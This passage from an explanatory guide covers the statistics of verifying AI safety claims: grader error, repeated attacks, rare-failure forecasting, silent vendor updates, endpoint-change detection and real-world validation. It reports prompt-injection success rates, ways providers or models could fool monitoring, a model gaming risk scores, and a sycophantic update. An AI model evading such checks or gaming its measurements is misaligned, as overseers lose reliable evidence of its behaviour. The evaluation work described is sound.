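p = (q − f) / (s − f)

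Suppose the pharmacy chain uses an AI model to grade 10,000 answers, and the grader flags 200 of them, so q is 2 per cent. If the grader flags 90 per cent of wrong answers (s) and 1 per cent of correct ones (f), the true failure rate is (0.02 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 1.1 per cent. About half of the 200 flags are false alarms, and the grader has missed about 11 wrong doses.

The correction becomes unreliable when failures are rare. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the same grader would flag about 1.1 per cent of answers, eleven times the true rate. The chain would also need a very precise estimate of f, the share of acceptable answers that the grader wrongly flags. If the grader had wrongly flagged 2 of 200 acceptable answers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for f would run from 0.12 to 3.6 per cent. An observed rate of 2 per cent would then be compatible with any true rate from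 zero to 2.1 per cent. It would be better for pharmacists to reread every flagged answer, to remove the false alarms, and a random sample of the others, to estimate the missed failures.

Missed failures also weaken a clean result. If the grader catches only 80 per cent of wrong doses, 2,995 answers without a flag support a failure rate of 0.125 per cent (0.1 / 0.8). To support 0.1 per cent, the chain would need 3,744 such answers.

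Because Anthropic grades conservatively, part of Fable 5.1's 5.33 per cent failure rate may be false alarms, but nobody outside the company can calculate how much without s and f. The formula also doesn't define what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) deals with this by calculating results under three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful responses, the next adds non-refusals, and the broadest also adds gibberish.

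### How repeated attempts use up a margin

If a safeguard fails on 0.1 per cent of attempts, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). This matters most when the attacker needs only one success, for example to steal a customer database.

To keep the chance that any of 1,000 attempts succeeds below 5 per cent, the failure rate has to be below about 1 in 19,500. Supporting such a rate takes about 58,400 failure-free trials, or about 58 for every attempt the deployer expects.

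The 63 per cent figure depends on the attempts being independent. Two chatbots could both fail 0.1 per cent of the time on average, one because it has the same small chance of failing on every query, and the other because it always fails on 1 query in 1,000 and never on the rest. An attacker who picks a query at random and sends it 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of success against the first chatbot but only a 0.1 per cent chance against the second. If the attacker picks a new query at random each time, the chance is 63 per cent against either. For the same reason, ten runs of one scenario provide less evidence about the failure rate than one run of each of ten scenarios.

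Real systems tend to fall between these two chatbots, as Claude Opus 4.5 did under Gray Swan's repeated attacks. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reports that attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1 per cent of the time with one attempt and 20.0 per cent of the time within 15. If the attempts had been independent, the rate within 15 would have been about 38 per cent. Against Claude Opus 5, attackers succeeded only 2.0 per cent of the time within 15 attempts, which is lower than the single-attempt rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who adapts could succeed more often.

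### Failures too rare to test for

For the most severe harms, the rule of three requires more trials than developers can practically run before deployment. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than this. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years, and the developer would probably have replaced the software well before then. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. Cars in service can eventually cover the remaining miles, but this exposes the public to the risk being measured.

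Aviation has stricter requirements. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their earlier work began with requirements that some safety-critical systems have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating that takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years with one system. In the earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded that critical software is often required to be more dependable than anyone can demonstrate.

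A Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with evidence, helps little. If an engineer initially considers all constant failure rates equally plausible, and a system then runs for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is t / (t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is only an even chance of another 1,000. Greater confidence has to come from the prior, and so from evidence other than the test.

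Engineers have also tried to reach very low failure rates by combining safeguards. If a model complies with 5 per cent of harmful requests and a filter misses 10 per cent, multiplying the two gives a failure rate of 0.5 per cent. That is correct only if the two fail independently. If the filter misses every request that the model complies with, the failure rate is 5 per cent. In experiments with conventional software, separately written versions of the same program tended to fail on the same inputs. A vendor who claims a lower failure rate from combining two safeguards therefore has to test them together, which again requires many trials.

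Importance sampling can reduce the number of trials needed. The tester creates an unsafe version of the model that often gives harmful answers, samples from it, and weights each harmful answer. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the real model to give an answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports using this method to estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 samples from the real model would contain no failures about 95 per cent of the time.

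However, each of those estimates is for one query, so the tester still has to know which queries people will send. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often twelve models consume extreme amounts of resources, but it uses a reference set of prompts that may not resemble a deployer's own. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that producing severe failures on purpose may itself be dangerous.

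### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that measures how close each test query comes to causing a failure, so the tester doesn't need to observe one.

1. For each query, the tester estimates the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces the harmful output. A query that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.1 per cent, although a single run would almost certainly count it as safe.
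2. The tester keeps the ten highest probabilities and converts each one, p, to a score of −log(−log p).
3. The tester plots these scores against the logarithm of how rare they are and fits a straight line. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a nearly straight line among the highest scores.
4. Extending the line gives a forecast for queries too rare to have appeared in the test.

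For example, suppose in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has 10⁻³. If the forecast follows a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here 3/4. The forecast is therefore about 10^(−2.25) for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 10^(−1.69), or 2 per cent, for the riskiest in 100,000, which is twenty times the highest probability in the test.

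The tester can use the forecast probabilities to calculate the chance of at least one failure in n queries as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of the i-th query. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single query is likely to cause a failure.

They tested the method on Claude models with up to 100,000 generated queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. In most of these experiments, the failure was one specific harmful sentence, because finding its probability takes little computation. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all test sizes, their forecasts of the worst query were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries.

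They also ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling whole answers and checking them for a key ingredient or step. In cases where no test query had an elicitation probability above 50 per cent but a later query did, the forecast correctly predicted this 75 per cent of the time.

These are good results for a forecast of something nobody has yet observed, but they are too imprecise to confirm most safety margins. A tenfold error would use up the pharmacy chain's entire safety factor.

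Jones and colleagues also made the problem easier than it is in practice. Their larger sets contained the same kinds of query as their tests, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. The researchers expect the method to work for billions of queries, but checking this would have been too expensive.

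Schwarzer and Niekum describe two ways the extrapolation can fail. First, the highest scores may rise faster than a straight line, which makes the forecast too low. Second, the test may lack a rare kind of query that appears in deployment, so the line describes only the common kinds. They demonstrated the second problem with a game in which a small model had to protect a password. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32 per cent of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a simulated deployment of 891 usually contained at least one.

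The forecasts also failed on prompts from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. The models were fairly small and the prompts came from one dataset, so the size of the error may not carry over to commercial systems. The direction of the error is still worrying, because a forecast that is too low makes the safety margin look larger than it is.

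Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In the password game, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. On the WildChat prompts, a version that changed the model as little as possible reduced it by a factor of about 3. Only a developer can do this training. They also caution that a model may learn to lower its risk scores without becoming safer, so they recommend checking the model with measurements not used in the training.

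A deployer can use the forecast more safely as a warning than as proof of safety. A forecast above the tolerable failure rate is a good reason to delay release, but one below it is reliable only if the line stays straight and the test contains every important kind of query. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after release, using the queries people send. The highest elicitation probability might then rise noticeably before the first serious failure, giving the developer time to act.

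## Checking that the tested system is the deployed one

The pharmacy chain's 2,995 answers without a wrong dose are evidence only about the system that gave them. If the vendor replaces the model or rewrites its instructions a week later, the website may look the same.

With conventional software, a buyer can check that the deployed version is the tested one by comparing hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents, so it changes if the file does. Most hosted AI models come without one. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, explain that a model's name points to a service that the vendor assembles for each request from parts it updates on separate schedules. They call a safety claim "unbound" if nobody can tell from the name which system the claim was about. An unbound claim may still be true of some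 system, but a buyer can't tell whether it is true of theirs.

### What can change under the same name

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the possible changes into three layers. The model layer consists of the weights and their numerical precision. A vendor can train the weights further or quantize them, which means storing each one with fewer bits (4 instead of 16, for example) to make the model cheaper to run. Quantizing usually changes the model's answers a little.

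The system layer is everything the vendor puts around the model. It includes the system prompt, the filters, the tools, the documents the model can search and the computing power it may use for each answer. It also includes routing, the rules that determine which model or server handles a request.

The surface layer is the difference between products built on the same model, such as a chatbot and the API. That difference can be large, as it was for Claude Fable 5.1.

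Abraham and Bucknall call a change in any layer a silent update if it materially affects what users experience and the vendor doesn't disclose it. One happened in the model layer in April 2025, when ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI blamed a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had evaluated GPT-4o a few days earlier couldn't know whether their findings still applied, as Ristea and Mavroudis point out.

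Anthropic made several system-layer changes to Claude Code in spring 2026. On 4 March, it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to make Claude Code faster. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, internal tests had found only slightly worse results on most tasks. On 26 March, Anthropic shipped a caching change with a bug. On 16 April, it told the model to be less wordy, and it later acknowledged that this instruction, combined with other prompt changes, had made Claude Code worse at coding. Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that neither the API nor the weights were affected, so a tester querying the same models through the API would have found nothing wrong.

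### What outsiders can verify

Abraham and Bucknall investigated whether vendors provide a chain of custody, a way for outsiders to check that the system a vendor serves is the one it evaluated. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) on 29 questions, including whether a customer can pin an exact version and whether the changelog mentions changes in refusals. Four more questions covered seven hosts, which run other companies' models: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

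One person did all the scoring, using public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the more than 270 entries of evidence justified the scores. Where every company scored zero on a question, the researchers looked for counterexamples.

| What the researchers looked for | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Published quantitative safety metrics | 7 |
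| A documented snapshot that customers can pin | 5 |
| Terms that permit outside benchmarking | 3 |
| A list of which snapshot each general name leads to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way to verify that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 |
| A usage policy tied to a particular model version | 0 |

The average score was 16.4 out of 37, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. The totals matter less than the fact that seven companies publish safety metrics and none lets anyone verify what the metrics describe. Chatbots are even more opaque, because none of the seven companies that run one discloses which model snapshot it uses.

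Anthropic partly identifies the snapshots it tested. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released version. But some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards, so not every figure describes the released model.

Even a detailed safety report may not identify the exact version of the system that was tested. OpenAI's forty-page system card for GPT-5 gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Developers call dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card doesn't say which snapshot produced the scores, so an auditor with API access can't tell which one to retest.

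DeepSeek has offered a model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024, and over nineteen months it used that name for ten successive releases. It listed the releases in its public notes, but a developer who tested deepseek-chat once and never read the notes would have ended up relying on results for a much older model.

Models offered under the same name can also run differently at different hosts. Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq, which serves the same weights, doesn't. A failure rate measured at one host is therefore only indirect evidence of the rate at another.

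Providers can make it easier to check that the deployed system is the one that was tested. Replicate, for example, identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator who records the hash can later return to the same files. The customer still has to trust Replicate to run the files that the hash identifies. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest addressing this with attestation, in which the provider's infrastructure produces cryptographic evidence of what it is running.

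Abraham and Bucknall caution that a zero means they found no public evidence, and that the company may keep good internal records. Nobody rescored the companies independently, so we don't know how often a second rater would have disagreed. Meta's API was behind a waiting list for part of the study, which limited what they could check. The zero for verification is probably their most reliable result, because a single counterexample would have overturned it and they searched for one. Verification is also a strict test, since a company passes only if outsiders can confirm the weights, the system prompt and the filters.

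The researchers propose requiring a new safety evaluation after a large shift in capabilities or refusals, updated documentation after a measurable drift in behaviour, and a public log entry for each new filter or system prompt. Their thresholds are only illustrations, and they concede that a vendor could keep its model steady on the reference prompts while its behaviour drifted on others.

### Contracts that restrict testing

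Six of the nine companies have terms that may restrict benchmarking. Cohere's terms are the most explicit, prohibiting use of its service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against building competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall think could plausibly extend to benchmarking. The total would be lower if they had counted only explicit bans.

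Vendors sometimes enforce the broader clauses. In 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under one of them, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. A pharmacy chain testing its own chatbot is in a very different position from a rival AI company, but it should read the terms before publishing results. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to protect good-faith testing for research and auditing.

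### A procedure for deployers

Without a chain of custody, a deployer can still find out whether the system has changed since the safety test:

1. Pin a snapshot. Use the most specific model name the vendor offers, because a general name such as deepseek-chat may lead to a new model without notice.
2. Record the full configuration on the day of the safety test. This means the host and region, the system prompt, the tools, the filter settings, the temperature (which controls randomness), the reasoning effort and any version code that comes back with the responses.
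3. Keep a fixed set of prompts and don't publish it. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that a vendor who knows the prompts could tune a new version to answer them as the old one did.
4. Run the set several times straight away to get a baseline, then re-run it on a schedule and after every announced change. Send the prompts through the product that customers use, at different times of day.
5. Compare the new answers with the baseline as distributions. If they differ by more than chance would explain, repeat the safety test.

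An unchanged model rarely gives the same answer twice because it picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so the check has to compare distributions of answers. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this variation, but other requests on the same server can still slightly alter the calculations.

### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

An endpoint is an address at which a provider serves a model through its API. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for whether two endpoints, or one endpoint at two different times, produce the same distribution of answers. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from both, and measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions where they have the same token. The distance between the two samples is:

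D = (average similarity within sample A) + (average similarity within sample B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

Suppose two answers from the old sample match in 12 positions on average, two from the new sample match in 14, and one from each match in only 9. Then D is 12 + 14 − (2 × 9) = 8. If the model hadn't changed, all three averages would be about the same and D would be near zero. To check whether chance could explain a D of 8, the tester shuffles the answers between the two samples many times, recalculating D each time. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give a D of 8 or more, the tester concludes that the distributions differ.

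With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4 per cent against changes such as quantization. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints from nine providers that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 of them differed from the weights Meta had released. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, and one differed from the original about as much as a different company's model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang, one of the researchers, is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose this and report that they shared nothing with any provider before publication.

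A failed test is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that the model has become less safe. Gao and colleagues found that D was only moderately related to accuracy on a set of coding problems.

The test can also miss changes. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that its power to detect quantization in smaller models stayed below 20 per cent and was usually close to 5 per cent, no better than the false-alarm rate of a test at the 5 per cent level. They also measured large distances between copies of the same model running on different software. A provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model is particularly hard to catch, because D grows with the square of the share of requests affected. Switching 10 per cent of requests produces a D only one hundredth as large as switching them all.

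Later methods are cheaper and more sensitive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use the probabilities that some APIs return with each token. They send the letter "x", ask for one token back, and compare each candidate token's average log probability with its earlier average. This can detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for the test from Gao and colleagues.

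Over more than four months, the team collected 1.7 million responses from 189 endpoints at ten providers and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, where customers might expect the most stability. The team could not confirm most of the changes. Two providers declined to share details, and two others didn't reply.

They found no changes at 19 OpenAI endpoints, but Ristea and Mavroudis concluded that none of the six OpenAI model names they studied was stable enough, even those with dated snapshots. Ristea and Mavroudis spent two months collecting 69,600 "system fingerprints", the codes that OpenAI returns to identify the configuration behind a response. Both findings could be right, because a fingerprint may change when OpenAI updates its servers in a way that barely affects the answers, and the log probability method flagged only large jumps. A deployer should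 treat a new fingerprint as a reason to re-run the prompt set.

Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method that detects changes to a model from its output alone. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output. At a temperature of zero, an unchanged model keeps alternating between the two tokens, but even a tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie.

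The tester finds border inputs by sending random short prompts three times each and keeping those that get different answers. Later checks sample five border inputs three times each. If a border input's two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same token all three times 25 per cent of the time, so one prompt is weak evidence of a change. The chance of this happening on all five is about 0.1 per cent.

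In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, the team found lasting changes at eight. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them, a redirect from one Mistral model to a completely different one. In a separate search of 131 endpoints, the team could not find border inputs for about a fifth, so the method did not work on those.

A provider could evade any of these methods by recognising the monitoring prompts and answering them with the old model. A mathematical proof that an answer came from a particular model would prevent this, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues note that such proofs take several minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters.

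### Detecting a fall in refusals

A prompt like "x" won't reveal that a vendor has loosened a filter against weapons questions, because the filter never comes into play. The fixed set therefore also needs harmful prompts, and the deployer needs enough of them to notice a fall in the refusal rate. For two samples of equal size, the number of prompts in each is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

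Here p₁ is the old refusal rate and p₂ is the new one. The value 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent, and 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent. For a fall from 99 to 97 per cent:

n = 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0291) / 0.0004 ≈ 765

The deployer would expect about 8 failures in the first sample of 765 and 23 in the second. That small fall triples the failure rate, which would use up a safety factor of 3. A fall from 99 to 98 per cent doubles the failure rate, and detecting it takes about 2,300 prompts in each sample. If the deployer uses the same prompts both times, these sample sizes are slightly larger than necessary, because differences between prompts cancel out, but the conclusion applies only to those prompts. Confidence bounds on the failure rate itself still need the larger samples that the rule of three requires.

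Frequent checks produce false alarms. A deployer who tests every week at the 5 per cent level should expect two or three a year from a system that hasn't changed. Tightening the level to 0.1 per cent nearly eliminates them but raises the required sample from 765 to about 1,665. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes an alternative that accumulates evidence using e-values, statistics that average no more than 1 if the system hasn't changed. In that case, the running product of the e-values has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20, however often the tester checks it.

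### Three faults that Anthropic's evaluations missed

A system can also change without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults that made Claude's responses worse in August and September 2025.

The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August made this worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a much worse experience than others.

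On 25 August, a faulty setting on one type of chip made several models occasionally produce stray tokens, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. In the same week, new code for choosing tokens exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that prepares a program to run on a chip. The bug sometimes excluded the most probable token, depending on unrelated factors, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

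Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, and tried changes on small groups of users first. It gives several reasons why these checks missed the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so benchmark scores barely changed. The evaluations were also noisy, and the symptoms differed between platforms. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen the faults.

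Anthropic reported a loss of quality and did not report an increase in harmful answers, but the same arithmetic would apply to safety. Suppose a model refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests on the right servers and 90 per cent on the wrong ones. With 0.8 per cent of requests misrouted, the overall refusal rate falls to 98.93 per cent, and detecting that drop would take about 310,000 prompts in each sample. With 16 per cent misrouted, the rate falls to about 97.6 per cent, and a test with 1,500 prompts in each sample would probably detect the drop if it ran during the worst hour.

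Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. But it was users' complaints that led it to investigate in late August, more than three weeks after the first fault began. Deployers can log the time, model name and host with each complaint from their own users, so that they can match a cluster of complaints to a change.

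## Testing with real cases and real users

Once the pharmacy chain knows which chatbot it is testing, it needs questions like the ones its customers ask. Testers tend to write complete, unambiguous questions, but a tired parent may leave out a child's weight or misread the answer.

The chain could run three kinds of test, listed from cheapest to most expensive. It could give the chatbot questions that pharmacists have already answered. It could run a silent trial, in which the chatbot answers live questions but only the testers see its answers. Or it could run a randomised trial, assigning some customers to the chatbot and others to their usual sources of advice, and compare what the two groups do.

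### Validation on past cases

To validate a system on past cases, a deployer takes a random sample of its own records, gives the system only the information available at the time, and compares the output with what happened. This puts nobody at risk, because the cases are over. The sample has to include uneventful cases as well as alarms, since a deployer who checks only the alarms can't tell how many failures the system missed.

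The best-known example concerns sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on the University of Michigan's records in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Their sample covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, or 7 per cent.

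Wong, Otles and colleagues measured discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They found an AUC of 0.63. Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

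When set to alert at a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18 per cent) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. It caught the other 843, for a sensitivity of 33 per cent and a positive predictive value of 12 per cent (843 / 6,971). Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics in time, or about 1 for every 38 hospitalisations flagged. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, clinicians who reassessed patients every time the score exceeded 6 would have needed to evaluate 109 to find one who developed sepsis within four hours.

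Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients. It said that doctors and nurses on a ward would use a higher threshold, and that each hospital should tune the model before using it. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

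The choice of threshold can't explain why the AUC was only 0.63, because the AUC summarises performance across all thresholds. The threshold does affect the number of alerts, but a score of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher threshold would have missed at least as many cases.

A better explanation is that the two sides defined sepsis differently. One of the study's authors says in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes alone, a definition he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Even if Epic's figure is correct, a hospital could therefore learn little from it about how well the model would warn its staff.

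Old records can also make a model look better than it is. The records include tests and drugs that doctors ordered because they already suspected sepsis, so a model can score well by detecting the doctors' suspicion. *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a later study in which the original model's accuracy was 87 per cent when researchers used predictions from the whole hospital stay. Accuracy fell to 62 per cent for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 per cent for those made before anyone ordered a blood culture. A hospital should therefore cut off each record when staff first acted on a suspicion, because a warning after that point is little use.

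One hospital's validation may not apply to another. The meta-analysis pooled three studies of Epic's original sepsis model, with a combined sample of 922,754, and calculated an AUC of 0.65. Its heterogeneity index was 99.7 per cent, so chance explains almost none of the variation between hospitals. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Epic's figure for its model that predicts unplanned readmissions was closer to what outsiders found, with a pooled AUC of 0.70 against the 0.73 that Epic had reported.

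To validate the chatbot, the pharmacy chain would run it on several thousand old customer questions and have two pharmacists mark its answers. This would show how often it gives a wrong dose when questions are phrased the way customers phrase them. It wouldn't show what customers would have asked next, or what they would have done with the answer.

### Telling a false claim from different conditions

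A vendor's claim may be true even if a hospital gets worse results, because the hospital's patients may differ from those in the vendor's tests.

Suppose a vendor tests a diagnostic system on a group of patients, 20 per cent of whom have the disease. The system has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent. A hospital then uses it on patients among whom only 2 per cent have the disease, and the sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

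| Out of 10,000 patients | Vendor's test (20% have the disease) | Hospital (2% have the disease) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 2,000 | 200 |
| Correct alerts | 1,600 | 160 |
| False alarms | 400 | 490 |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 25% |

The general formula, where s is the sensitivity, c is the specificity and π is the prevalence (the share of patients who have the disease), is:

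positive predictive value = sπ / [sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)]

The vendor could truthfully report that 80 per cent of alerts were correct, while three out of four alerts at the hospital are false alarms. To check the claim, the hospital should compare its own sensitivity and specificity with the vendor's. If the system caught 160 of 200 patients with the disease and wrongly flagged 490 of the other 9,800, the claim holds and the lower prevalence explains the whole difference.

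If the system caught only 100 of the 200, its sensitivity is 50 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 43 to 57 per cent. The lower prevalence alone can't explain the shortfall. The claim could still be true of the vendor's own patients, who may have had more advanced disease that was easier to detect. The hospital can check this by repeating the analysis with the vendor's definition of the disease and a similar mix of patients. If it still can't reproduce the claimed figure, the claim was probably false, or something in the hospital's installation is broken.

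This check needs enough patients with the disease. A sample of 1,000 patients would include only about 20 who have it. If the system caught 16 of them, the confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 56 to 94 per cent, which is too wide to confirm or refute the vendor's claim of 80 per cent.

Prevalence can't directly explain the low AUC of Epic's original model, because the AUC compares one patient who has sepsis with one who doesn't, however many of each there are. The definition of sepsis, the timing of the predictions and the mix of patients could each explain it. Whatever the cause, a hospital needs its own results to decide whether to rely on the alerts. The cause matters more when the hospital is deciding whether to complain to the vendor, retune the system or use it on different patients.

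### Licence-plate alerts in Roseville

The same distinction applies to a finding from California that the press covered widely in 2026. Flock Safety sells cameras that read the licence plates of passing cars and alert the police when one matches a list of wanted vehicles. In a statement on its website, the Roseville Police Department reports that it reviewed 1,427 alerts about stolen vehicles or vehicles linked to felonies, and that the cameras had misread the plate in 1,011 of them (71 per cent). The alerts date from 2023 and 2024, according to Davis Vanguard's *Roseville Police Find Flock Cameras Misread 71% of License Plate Alerts* (2026).

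The 71 per cent inaccuracy figure is a share of alerts, not of all the plates that the cameras read. Flock claims that its cameras correctly read more than 96 per cent of licence-plate characters under optimal conditions. The two figures measure different things, although Forrester's *Rules Of The Road*, a consultancy's commentary, presents the difference between "96% accuracy and 71% inaccuracy" as a gap between testing and real use.

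The accuracy claimed for a system and the accuracy measured in deployment could differ widely without either figure being wrong, if one counts characters and the other counts whole licence plates. California plates usually have seven characters. If a camera reads each character correctly 96 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it reads the whole plate correctly only 75 per cent of the time (0.96⁷).

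The second calculation shows that a 71 per cent misread rate among alerts doesn't imply that the cameras misread most plates, because wanted cars are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that a million cars pass the cameras, 40 of them wanted, and the cameras read 95 per cent of plates correctly. They raise 38 correct alerts. They also misread about 50,000 plates, and if 1 misreading in 500 happens to match a plate on the wanted list, they raise 100 false alerts. About 72 per cent of the alerts are then misreads.

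It doesn't confirm Flock's claim either. To test the claim, Roseville would need to check a random sample of all the plates its cameras read. The count of alerts also leaves out wanted cars that the cameras failed to recognise, and Davis Vanguard reports that police encountered missed vehicles, blurry images and late alerts.

Flock responded that Roseville's installation was unusual. The city had set up its cameras to photograph only the backs of cars, to avoid recording drivers' faces. Flock also said that the hardware was old, and that the cameras were higher and further from the traffic than it normally recommends. If so, its 96 per cent figure may be true of installations set up differently from Roseville's. But a buyer could reasonably ask what the figure would be under its own conditions. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* notes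 that Flock has claimed accuracies from 93 to 99 per cent at various times.

Flock says accuracy has since improved considerably. According to Interia's *Policyjne kamery myliły tablice w 7 na 10 alertów. Protesty w USA*, an article on a Polish news site, Roseville's police have not confirmed this and have not yet analysed the full data for 2025 and 2026. In one week of April 2025, the cameras misread 16 of the 17 plates they flagged. That sample is too small to establish a trend, but it gives no sign of an improvement by then.

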